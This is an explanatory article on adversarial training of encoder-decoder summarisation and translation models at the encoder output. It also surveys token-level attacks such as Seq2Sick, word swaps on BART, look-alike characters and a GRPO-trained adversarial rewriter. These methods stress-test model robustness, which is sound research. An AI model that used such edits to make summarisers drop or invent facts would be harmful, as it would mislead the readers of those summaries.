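# Adversarial training on encoder outputs in sequence-to-sequence text generation

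## Encoder-decoder models, adversarial examples and the discreteness of text

Adversarial training on encoder outputs is a method for making a text-generating language model less sensitive to small changes in its input. It applies to models with an encoder, which converts the source text into a matrix of numbers, and a decoder, which writes new text from that matrix. At each training step, an algorithm computes a small change to the matrix that makes the correct output less likely, then adjusts the model's weights to make that output likely again despite the change. *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to summarisation. In one of its examples, a model described a footballer as Indian when the article called him Ram Gupta and as Vietnamese when it called him Minh Nguyen.

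Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where researchers perturb the pixels. Words are discrete and cannot be changed by such small amounts, so the method perturbs the matrix of encoder outputs instead.

### From source text to encoder output

Sequence-to-sequence models map one text onto another, as in translation or summarisation. Most of them use the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Work on encoder outputs repeatedly uses two models, BART, from Lewis, Liu and colleagues' *BART* (2019), and T5, from Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues' *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Most newer language models have no separate encoder. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models at turning knowledge graphs into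 text, includes only two encoder-decoder families, T5 and T5Gemma 2. Google DeepMind released T5Gemma 2 in December 2025, so encoder-decoder models are still being developed.

T5 treats every task as generating output text from input text, with a short prefix that names the task. In an example from Raffel and colleagues, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the correct output is "Das ist gut." Their baseline model has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers.

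A tokeniser first cuts the source text x into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 entries. If each word and punctuation mark here makes one token, and an end-of-text marker follows, then x has n = 10 tokens. Each token is at this stage only an entry number, which the model looks up in its embedding table, a matrix with one row of 768 learned numbers for each vocabulary entry. The row for "good" is the same in every sentence.

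The ten vectors then pass through the encoder. In each layer, self-attention adds a weighted average of information from all positions to each position's vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The last layer produces the encoder output H, a matrix with n rows and d columns, which here is 10 by 768, or 7,680 numbers. Row 8 still corresponds to "good", but it depends on all ten tokens, so the same word gives a different row in a different sentence.

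The decoder writes the target text y one token at a time. Each of its layers has self-attention over the tokens written so far and a feed-forward network. Between the two sits cross-attention, the operation that brings in the encoder output. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) defines its three ingredients: queries, which are a linear map of the decoder's own vectors, and keys and values, which are linear maps of the encoder output. With S for the matrix of decoder vectors, one attention head computes

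$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(S W_q)(H W_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) H W_v .$$

The three W matrices hold learned weights, and $d_k$ is the number of columns in the keys. The product inside the brackets gives a score for every pair of target and source positions. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses each row of weights to compute a weighted average of the rows of $HW_v$. When the next token should be "gut", a well-trained head might put most of its weight on row 8.

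Because H appears twice in this formula, changing it alters both the attention weights and the vectors being averaged, in every decoder layer. In BART, too, each decoder layer has cross-attention over the encoder's final layer. The decoder receives information about the source text only through H.

In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) tried to save computation by keeping cross-attention in only one out of six decoder layers. The average score of their test model fell from 47.8 to 46.5, and they rejected the change. The released models instead merge cross-attention with the decoder's self-attention in a single module, and H still enters every decoder layer. This merge lowered the score by only about 0.3 points.

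After the last decoder layer, a linear map produces one score for each vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the 32,000 scores into a probability distribution over the next token. Greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, appends the most probable token to the output and runs the decoder again until it produces an end marker.

### Teacher forcing and the loss

During training, the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens instead of its own choices, which it receives during generation. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that, for T5, the training program shifts the target text one place to the right, behind a start token, and feeds it to the decoder. At the position where "gut" should come, the decoder's input is then "Das ist", whatever the model would have written itself. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the program compute the predictions for all positions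 of the target in a single pass.

The training loss measures how improbable the model makes the correct text. For a target of m tokens it is the summed cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, H).$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95 to the five target tokens "Das", "ist", "gut", the full stop and the end marker. The loss is then about 1.12. If a change to H cuts the probability of "gut" to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss rises to 2.73. Software often divides the sum by m, which only changes the scale.

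An adversarial perturbation raises this loss, which is only a proxy for damage to the generated text. Under teacher forcing, a wrong word at position 3 has no effect on position 4, because the decoder is given the correct word instead. During generation, the decoder uses the wrong word as input when it predicts the words that follow.

Researchers use other measures to score finished texts. ROUGE, introduced for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the words, word sequences or word pairs that a generated summary shares with human-written summaries. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, gives the share of a translation's short word sequences that also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Both are usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, Lewis and colleagues reported a ROUGE-1 score (overlap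 of single words) of 45.14 for BART, against 16.30 for copying the opening of the article.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from an ordinary one but makes a model give the wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that changes too small to see could arbitrarily alter an image classifier's prediction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified an image by moving every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

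Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up when they all push the same way. For example, a single unit might compute a weighted sum of 150,000 inputs, with each weight 0.01 in size. Moving every input by 0.007 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. If changes of the same size are made in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by only about 0.03.

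Adversarial training puts such inputs into the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as one formula, which later work on text has taken over. For N training examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\, L(x_i+\delta,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ the input and correct output of the i-th example, δ the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of perturbations that the designer allows. For fixed weights, the maximum is the loss under the allowed perturbation that raises it most. The sum, divided by N, averages this worst-case loss over the examples, and training minimizes the average over θ. If the worst-case loss is small for an example, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ does much harm to it, but this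 guarantee does not extend to perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, because the loss is too irregular a function of δ. Researchers usually approximate it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the gradient, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several. Even with these approximations, adversarial training greatly reduced errors on adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues' network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of them after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Two networks that they trained on images with random noise instead still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. On CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

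The set $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a ball: all perturbations whose size is at most a radius ε. Size needs a definition, and the common ones disagree. For the two-number perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4):

- The L2 norm is the ordinary length, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.
- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, 0.4.
- The Frobenius norm extends the L2 norm to matrices. It is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so a matrix with the single row (0.3, −0.4) has Frobenius norm 0.5.

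With ε = 0.45, this δ is allowed under the L∞ norm but not under the L2 or Frobenius norm. An L∞ bound limits each number separately, so all of them can change by ε at once, whereas an L2 or Frobenius bound limits the combined size of the changes.

### Why text does not fit the formula

The formula contains the sum x + δ. In an image, a pixel with brightness 0.50 can become 0.507, and the result is still an image. A token, however, is an index into a vocabulary table. If "good" is entry 5,000, there is no entry 5,000.3, and entry 5,001 can be any word. The loss has no derivative with respect to this index, so no gradient points to a slightly more damaging word.

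The size of a change to text is also hard to bound. An adversary can alter most of the pixels in an image without anyone noticing, but changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) illustrate this by replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) in a German sentence about a policeman and a group of protesters. They consider sequence-to-sequence models harder to attack than image classifiers because successful changes tend to be large enough for a reader to see.

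One way round the problem is to perturb the continuous embeddings instead of the discrete tokens. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this with a recurrent network that classified texts. A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, and an outside attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they no longer presented the method as a defence. They proposed it only as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a model to generalise from its training data. On film reviews, a variant that needs no labels cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

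Cheng and colleagues tested whether perturbed embeddings can be turned back into text by choosing the words with the nearest vectors. They searched for a perturbation that would force a chosen keyword into a summarisation model's output, without restricting it to real words, and then replaced each perturbed vector with its nearest neighbour in the embedding table. All 100 attempts failed. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, even the nearest word vector can be far away, and the replacement removed the perturbation's effect. Their working attack maps back to real words after every optimisation step, which keeps the text valid, but this mapping takes more computation than any other part of the step.

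### Three places to make a change

An encoder-decoder model therefore has three points where the input can be altered: the tokens, the embeddings and the encoder output. Changing the tokens produces text that a person could have typed, but finding the harmful changes requires searching a large space. The ten-token example above has about 320,000 variants that differ in one token and about 46 billion that differ in two.

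The embeddings and the encoder output H are both n × d matrices of real numbers, and any small matrix δ of the same shape can be added to either. Every operation between them and the loss L is a matrix product, a softmax, a normalisation or a simple function applied to each entry. These operations are all differentiable, except at isolated points that cause no trouble in practice. The gradient ∂L/∂H is therefore also an n × d matrix, whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of H increases. Ordinary training already computes this matrix, because backpropagation uses it to calculate the gradients for the encoder's weights.

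Gupta and colleagues chose the encoder output on these grounds. Attacks on text classifiers often query the model again and again with different words, and they judged this infeasible for text generation, where every query means running the decoder once per output token. Gradient-guided attacks such as Cheng and colleagues' need fewer runs, but adversarial training would have to repeat the search for each example at each step. Adding a matrix to H takes one gradient and one addition. (Gupta and colleagues also call H an embedding, although it comes from the far end of the encoder and its rows depend on the whole text.)

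Miyato and colleagues' reservation also applies to the encoder output. There are finitely many texts of ten tokens, so the encoder can produce only finitely many matrices of that length, and H + δ will almost never be one of them. A small ε also does not correspond to a small edit of the text. Replacing "Ram Gupta" with "Minh Nguyen" changes several token embeddings, and the encoder carries the difference into every row of H. The size of the change in H depends on the model, and the min-max formula does not keep it below ε.

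## How token-level attacks search for damaging edits

A token-level attack has to choose which positions in the source text to change and what to put there. Some attacks run the model on every candidate edit, while others estimate the effect of an edit from a gradient. This difference largely determines whether the search is fast enough to repeat at every training step.

### What counts as a successful attack

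If a tiny change to the pixels alters an image classifier's answer, the classifier has made a mistake, but a translation or summary should change when the meaning of its source changes. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes that an adversarial example must preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side. Changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" fails this test because it changes the source's meaning, no matter how much the translation changes.

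They also turned the criterion into a score. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1, and d the relative drop in the output's similarity to the reference translation. An attack succeeds if s + d is greater than 1, so the output must lose a larger share of its similarity than the source does. They measured both with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters and agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did.

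The score adds how much of the source an edit preserves to how much it damages the translation. In tests that changed up to three words per sentence, only swapping letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi", consistently scored above 1. For a Transformer translating French into English, these typos scored 0.87 for preservation and 0.22 for damage, a total of 1.09. Unrestricted word replacements did slightly more damage (0.25) but preserved less of the source (0.73), for a total of 0.98. A character-based measure may favour typos, which leave most characters in place.

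### Estimating the effect of a swap from the gradient

Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding. Write $e(v)$ for the embedding of word v and $g_i$ for the gradient at position i. Replacing the word $x_i$ with v then changes the loss by approximately

$$(e(v) - e(x_i))^{\top} g_i .$$

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, that "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.5), and that the gradient of the loss at that point is (0.2, −0.4). Replacing "good" with "fine" at (1.5, 0.0) should raise the loss by 0.3, and replacing it with "nice" at (0.8, 0.9) should lower it by 0.2. A distant word such as "banana" at (3.0, −0.5) gets the highest estimate, 0.8, but a linear estimate is least reliable over long distances, and "banana" changes the meaning.

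Michel and colleagues tested a version of the attack that can replace a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours in embedding space. This reduces both problems but doesn't reliably prevent them. In one of their examples, the attack replaced "pourquoi" (why) with "interrogez" (interrogate).

In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) used only the direction of the gradient. Their algorithm randomly selects 15% or 25% of the source words, depending on the model. For each selected word $x_i$, a language model that reads the context on both sides proposes the ten most probable words. The algorithm replaces $x_i$ with the candidate $v$ whose difference $e(v) - e(x_i)$ has the highest cosine similarity with the gradient of the translation loss. Cosine similarity ignores distance, so in the example above "fine" (0.95) would be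 chosen over "banana" (0.80). The language model keeps the sentence fluent, but a word that fits the context can still change the meaning, as when "Tuesday" replaces "Monday".

The inputs are "doubly" adversarial because the algorithm also changes the earlier target words fed to the decoder under teacher forcing. It replaces 15% or 50% of them, mostly at positions that attend strongly to the changed source words. The words that the decoder must predict stay correct. This trains the decoder on the kind of errors that can occur in its own earlier output during generation.

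### Seq2Sick: gradient steps that end on real words

Seq2Sick, the attack by Cheng and colleagues that maps back to real words after every step, can alter all positions at once. It searches for a perturbation δ of the embedding matrix that minimises

$$J(E+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{w \in W} \lVert e_i + \delta_i - w\rVert_2 ,$$

under the condition that every $e_i + \delta_i$ is the vector of a real word. Here E is the matrix of source embeddings with rows $e_i$, $\delta_i$ is the i-th row of δ, and W is the set of all word vectors. J is an attack loss, which is low when the attack works, and the two λs are weights.

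The middle term, called group lasso, limits the number of changed words. In each iteration, the algorithm shortens every row of δ by a fixed amount. If the amount is 0.2, a row of length 0.9 shrinks to 0.7, and a row of length 0.15 becomes zero, so its word stays the same. A penalty on squared lengths would shrink rows in proportion to their length and leave nearly all of them nonzero. The last term, which Cheng and colleagues call gradient regularisation, pulls the vectors towards real words, so the final mapping moves them less. Each iteration runs a backward pass, shortens the rows, takes a gradient step and replaces each vector with the nearest word vector.

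The attack loss J depends on the goal. For a non-overlapping output, a different word must win at every position. If $z_t(v)$ is the decoder's score for word v at position t, before the softmax, and $s_t$ is the original output word, the loss is

$$J = \sum_{t} \max\{-\kappa,\; z_t(s_t) - \max_{v \neq s_t} z_t(v)\}.$$

If the original word scores 5.1 and the highest-scoring alternative scores 4.3, the position adds 0.8 to the loss. The term becomes negative once the alternative scores higher than the original, and it stops decreasing once the alternative leads by the margin κ, so the attack gains nothing from widening the lead further.

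In a targeted keyword attack, chosen words must appear somewhere in the output. For one keyword k, the loss is

$$J = \min_{t} \max\{-\kappa,\; \max_{v \neq k} z_t(v) - z_t(k)\}.$$

The minimum over t selects the position where the keyword is closest to being the highest-scoring token. With several keywords, the algorithm adds up their losses and excludes any position that a keyword already occupies, because it could otherwise target the same position for two keywords.

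Cheng and colleagues tested token-level attacks on recurrent networks in 2018. On news sentences averaging 30 to 36 words, changing two or three words produced a summary that differed from the original at every word position in 84% to 86% of cases. The attack could force one chosen keyword into over 99% of summaries, but three keywords into only 37% to 43%, and that took about nine changed words. In English-German translation, it forced one keyword into the output every time, changing 1.8 words on average. The success rate was 17% lower against a Transformer with subword tokens.

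Many of these examples fail Michel and colleagues' criterion. To force the words "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages, the algorithm changed "north korea is entering" to "north detectives is apprehended". Because the edited input mentions detectives, a summary that mentions police is partly correct. Cheng and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to check whether the edits preserved meaning. Its result changed for only 2.2% of 500 sentences, but an edit can change a sentence's subject without changing its sentiment.

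### The word-swap attack on BART

Neither of these studies attacked a pre-trained model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Precisely the Point*, measured how small edits affect BART after fine-tuning on three tasks: summarising news articles (XSum), describing a person from a table of facts (WikiPerson) and continuing a conversation (Dialogue NLI). They attacked 2,000 examples from each dataset with a search that uses no gradients:

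1. BART generates an output from the original text, and the program computes its BLEU score against the reference.
2. The program deletes each source word in turn and records how much this lowers BART's score for the reference text. This drop is the word's salience, and the program ranks the words by it.
3. Starting with the most salient word, the program tries the ten nearest neighbours in embedding space, one after another. BART generates a complete new output for each. The program keeps the first neighbour that lowers the BLEU score and moves on to the next word.
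4. The search stops when the BLEU score reaches zero or the edit distance to the original text exceeds 30.

| Task | Measure | Original | Attacked | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | ROUGE-L | 35.96 | 32.83 | −8.75% |
| | FactCC | 16.74 | 14.18 | −15.53% |
| | QuestEval | 43.46 | 41.20 | −5.20% |
| Table-to-text | PARENT precision | 57.61 | 54.01 | −6.24% |
| | PARENT recall | 97.54 | 93.17 | −4.41% |
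| | PARENT F1 | 71.56 | 67.19 | −6.11% |
| Dialogue | Perplexity, reference reply | 10.30 | 12.01 | +16.48% |
| | Perplexity, consistent replies | 22.08 | 22.75 | +2.95% |
| | Hit@1 | 37.64 | 35.62 | −5.67% |

The percentages are the ones Wu and colleagues reported, which differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded scores. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference by the longest common sequence of words. FactCC uses a classifier to estimate whether the source supports the summary, and QuestEval uses question answering. PARENT compares a description with both the table and a reference text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means the model assigns the reply a lower probability. Hit@1 is the share of conversations in which the candidate reply with the lowest perplexity is consistent with what came before.

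The attacks did moderate damage to summaries on average, about three ROUGE-L points, but individual summaries could contain serious errors. In one article about an internet court in Hangzhou, the search removed the city from the court's name and changed a few other words. BART then placed the court in South Korea, although the next sentence still mentioned Hangzhou.

Some of the edits also changed the meaning of the source. For summarisation, a classifier that checks whether the altered sentences are consistent with the originals gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100. In another example, the search changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "injuries" to "accident", and BART generated a summary in which two aeroplanes had crashed and one had landed on its roof. The source does not mention a roof, but the plural suggests more than one aeroplane.

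This problem is worse for tables, where nearly every word is a fact. For example, the search changed a musician's name from Adam Darski to Damien Darski, his band from Behemoth to Dream, and his birth month from June to April. BART copied the new facts correctly, but a correct copy loses points when the reference text contains the old ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tables are hard to edit without changing their meaning, and report no consistency score for this task. The fall in PARENT is therefore weaker evidence of fragility than the summarisation results.

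### Newer attacks on summarisation and translation

An attacker who knows which part of the input a model relies on can skip most of the search. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) edited only the opening sentences, which news summarisers tend to rely on, and chose words by TF-IDF, a word-frequency statistic that needs no model. Before the attack, 87.4% of BART-large's summaries of news collections included the lead sentence. Synonym replacement reduced this to 36.24%, and character deletion reduced it to 17.43%. For GPT-3.5, synonym replacement reduced the rate only from 92.7% to 87.34%, but replacing a word with look-alike characters reduced it to 36.6%.

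Look-alike characters leave the text unchanged for a human reader but give the tokeniser different input, so they fit Michel and colleagues' criterion well. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) gives an example where one Cyrillic letter in "silicon" made the summary omit the article's lead sentence, which contained its main technical result.

Other recent attacks search on a substitute model instead of the target. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) collected the target model's answers to 50 texts, grouped them into clusters and trained a small classifier to predict a text's cluster. They searched for damaging word changes on this classifier, then sent each finished text to the target once. The attack changed the target's answer in up to 50.81% of classification cases, and an extension to translation did more damage than earlier attacks.

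*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. The algorithm keeps a beam of 50 versions of the text. In each iteration, it uses gradients to propose 64 token swaps per version, then scores the roughly 3,200 candidates without translating any of them. Across five languages and three translation models, the average xCOMET score for translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for simple paraphrasing.

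In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write texts that are hard to translate. During training, the model produced several rewrites of each text, two translation systems translated them into Italian, and a quality estimator scored the results. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce rewrites that translated badly. Once trained, the model rewrites each text in a single generation, without a search. On the WMT25 test set, average translation quality on the COMET scale fell from 0.63 to 0.48, while rewrites from the untrained model scored 0.64. Zogaj and colleagues had also trained the model on WMT25, but they report a similar effect on older test sets. With longer training, the model collapsed into repeating phrases such as "high stake".

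Both of these 2026 methods are meant to produce harder translation tests, and neither requires the source to keep its meaning. Kalikman and colleagues' algorithm turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into a sentence about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market. A correct translation of the original would be wrong for the new text, so the two could not be paired as adversarial training data. Zogaj and colleagues reward semantic similarity above a threshold, mainly to keep the training stable.

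Attacks on speech translation avoid the discrete search because audio is continuous. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used gradients to alter the audio, with teacher forcing on the translation they wanted the system to produce.

### The cost of searching inside a training loop

With T5's vocabulary of 32,000 entries, there are about 16 million ways to replace one token in a 500-token article and about 128 trillion ways to replace two.

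Wu and colleagues' attack tests far fewer candidates. To rank the words of a 500-word article, BART scores the reference 501 times, once for the full article and once with each word deleted. The swaps could require up to 5,000 generated summaries, ten for each word, but the edit limit usually ends the search earlier. Suppose each successful swap adds five to the edit distance, and the search ends after seven successes. If one word in three yields a success, after five attempts on average, and the other 14 words use all ten attempts, the search generates 7 × 5 + 14 × 10 = 175 summaries. One pass through the 204,045 training articles in XSum would then require about 36 million summaries.

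Scoring a known summary takes much less compute than generating a new one. With teacher forcing, one decoder run scores all 25 reference tokens, while generating 25 tokens takes 25 runs, so generating 175 summaries takes 4,375 runs. BLEU requires generated text, but the loss L, which adversarial training is meant to raise, can be computed without it. An attack that chose its swaps by L would need one decoder run per candidate.

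| Search on the 500-token article | Model runs needed to choose the edits |
|---|---|
| All single-token swaps, scored by loss | about 16 million forward passes |
| Word-swap attack, judged by BLEU | 501 forward passes and about 175 generated summaries |
| Word-swap attack, judged by loss | about 676 forward passes |
| Gradient-guided swaps, chosen at once | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

Gupta and colleagues object to repeated querying because generating each output token takes computation. This objection applies to judging candidates by BLEU, which requires generating the output, but not to judging them by loss. Even with loss, querying would be impractical in training, because it would take 676 forward passes per article, while an ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. The main obstacle is the number of candidates, which would also be a problem for a classifier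 of long texts.

Gradient-guided swaps avoid this obstacle. One backward pass gives the gradient at all 500 positions, and one matrix product then estimates the effect of each of the 16 million single-token swaps. Michel and colleagues found that this product takes no more computation than the model's output scores. When they trained on sentences with three swaps, chosen together, training took less than twice as long as usual. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey found that generating their adversarial inputs added at most 20% to the time. Wu and colleagues combined gradient-guided swaps with an embedding-level perturbation, and their training method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning of BART and used 1.7 times the memory.

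Token-level training is therefore feasible for text generation, and Gupta and colleagues' argument does not rule it out. The main advantages of perturbing the encoder output instead are that the perturbation can be small enough for the linear estimate to hold and that it needs no list of acceptable replacement words. A gradient-guided swap has to jump to another word's vector, where the estimate may be wrong, and it can change the meaning so that the reference summary no longer fits. Speed is at most a smaller advantage, because perturbing the encoder output also takes an extra forward and backward pass, at least through the decoder.

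## Computing a worst-case perturbation of the encoder output

The inner step is to find the perturbation δ, within a radius ε, that most increases the loss on the correct target text. At the encoder output, this takes one gradient and a short formula.

### One gradient through the decoder

The model's weights stay fixed during the inner step, which runs as follows:

1. The encoder reads the source text x once and produces H. The program stores H and treats it as a constant.
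2. The decoder runs on H with teacher forcing, and the program computes the loss L of the target text y.
3. Backpropagation works back from L through the decoder and stops at H. The result is the gradient g = ∂L/∂H.
4. A formula turns g into δ, and the program adds δ to H.

The loss L has one term per target token, so its gradient g is the sum of the gradients of these terms. Self-attention in the decoder also links the tokens, so the information that cross-attention takes from H at the position that predicts "ist" can affect the prediction of "gut". Backpropagation includes this effect in g.

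The gradient also combines the effects of all decoder layers. Write A for the attention weights of one cross-attention head, Q for its queries and V = HW_v for its values, so that the head's output is AV. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to this output, the head contributes

$$A^{\top} G\, W_v^{\top} \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, B^{\top} Q\, W_k^{\top}$$

to ∂L/∂H, where B is the gradient with respect to the attention scores:

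$$B_{ti} = A_{ti}\Big[(GV^{\top})_{ti} - \sum_{j} A_{tj}\,(GV^{\top})_{tj}\Big].$$

The first term covers changes to the vectors that the head averages, and the second covers changes to the attention weights. B is positive where giving source position i more weight would raise the loss, and negative where it would lower it. Both terms contain the factor $A_{ti}$, so a source token that no head attends to has a gradient close to zero.

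Every cross-attention head in every decoder layer uses the same H, so backpropagation sums their contributions to the gradient. For an early layer, G includes the effect of that layer's output on later layers. The sum is therefore the exact gradient with respect to H, and one backward pass computes it.

A second inner step needs a new gradient at H + δ, but the encoder doesn't have to run again. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations this way in DeepSC, a Transformer that sends sentences over a noisy radio channel. To attack the encoder output, they backpropagated only through the parts of the system after it. Perturbing the embeddings also requires a pass through the encoder at every step.

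The saving is large in summarisation because the source is much longer than the target. With a 500-token article and a 25-token summary, a pass through the decoder of T5's baseline model takes roughly a fifth as much arithmetic as a pass through its encoder. Most of the decoder's arithmetic goes into recomputing the cross-attention keys and values, which change whenever δ changes. Five inner steps at the encoder output therefore take about as much computation as one step at the embeddings.

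### The worst perturbation under a linear approximation

For a small δ, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(H+\delta) \approx L(H) + g\cdot\delta .$$

Here g · δ is the sum of the products of matching entries of g and δ. The inner step now maximizes this sum over all δ in the allowed ball, which has a closed-form solution for the common norms.

An L∞ bound limits each entry of δ separately, so each product is largest when its entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the entry of g. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

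$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} |g_{ij}| = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 .$$

The L1 norm $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries.

For an L2 or Frobenius bound, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that g · δ is at most $\lVert g\rVert_2 \lVert\delta\rVert_2$, with equality when δ points in the same direction as g. The best choice is therefore

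$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2 .$$

The norm that measures the rise is the dual of the norm that bounds δ. L1 is the dual of L∞, and L2 is its own dual.

Take a gradient with three entries, g = (0.3, −0.4, 0), and ε = 0.1:

| Bound | Perturbation δ | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.07 |
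| L2 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the target text's probability, so a rise of 0.07 cuts that probability by about 7%, and a rise of 0.05 by about 5%.

FGSM uses only the signs of g. If the third entry were 0.001 instead of 0, FGSM would move that coordinate by the full 0.1, although this would add only 0.0001 to the rise in the loss. The L2 solution would barely move it. At the encoder output, FGSM therefore changes all rows equally, even those of tokens that the decoder hardly attends to, while the L2 perturbation mostly changes rows with large gradients.

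The gap between the two predicted rises grows with the number of entries, and the encoder output for the ten-token example has 7,680. If every entry of g were 0.01 in size and ε were 0.01, the predicted rise would be 0.77 under the L∞ bound and 0.009 under the L2 bound.

Slim and colleagues call ε‖g‖₁ the damage budget. It needs only the gradient on clean text, so it can be used to estimate a layer's vulnerability before running any attack. In DeepSC, it correctly ranked three attack points by vulnerability. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, in many standard image networks with freshly initialised weights, ‖g‖₁ grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions, which is a reason to expect a larger damage budget for larger inputs.

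### Comparison with random noise

Adding random noise to H would be simpler, since it needs no gradient. In a space with many dimensions, however, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. Let D = n × d be the number of entries in H, and let δ be a perturbation of length ε in a random direction. Then g · δ is zero on average, and its standard deviation is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt{D}} .$$

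Under the linear approximation, half of all random perturbations lower the loss, while a perturbation of the same length along the gradient raises it by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$, which is √D times the typical change from a random one. This factor is only 1.7 in the three-number example, but about 88 for the ten-token source text and about 620 for a 500-token article, where D = 384,000.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as searching noisy examples for the hard ones.

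### Where the linear approximation fails

Gupta and colleagues used a single FGSM step. They argue that this step increases the loss most, so the perturbed encoder output "must lead to the worst generated summary" within the ε ball. This is true of the linear approximation to the loss but not generally of the loss itself, because the gradient gives the slope only at H, and the slope can change before the perturbation reaches the edge of the ball.

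An example with one coordinate shows this. Suppose that a change δ raises the loss by 2δ − 20δ² and that ε = 0.1. The slope at zero is 2, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.1, where its linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.2. The actual rise there is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. FGSM has stepped past the worst point in the ball, δ = 0.05, where the loss is 0.05 higher than at the start.

The argument also equates the highest loss with the worst summary, although the loss is only a proxy. A perturbation can lower the probability of the reference summary by making a good paraphrase more likely, and a smaller rise in the loss can come from a wrong name. (Their pseudocode also differs from their formula. It adds the gradient itself, multiplied by a step size, instead of its sign, and caps the entries at ε. Read literally, the cap doesn't limit negative entries.)

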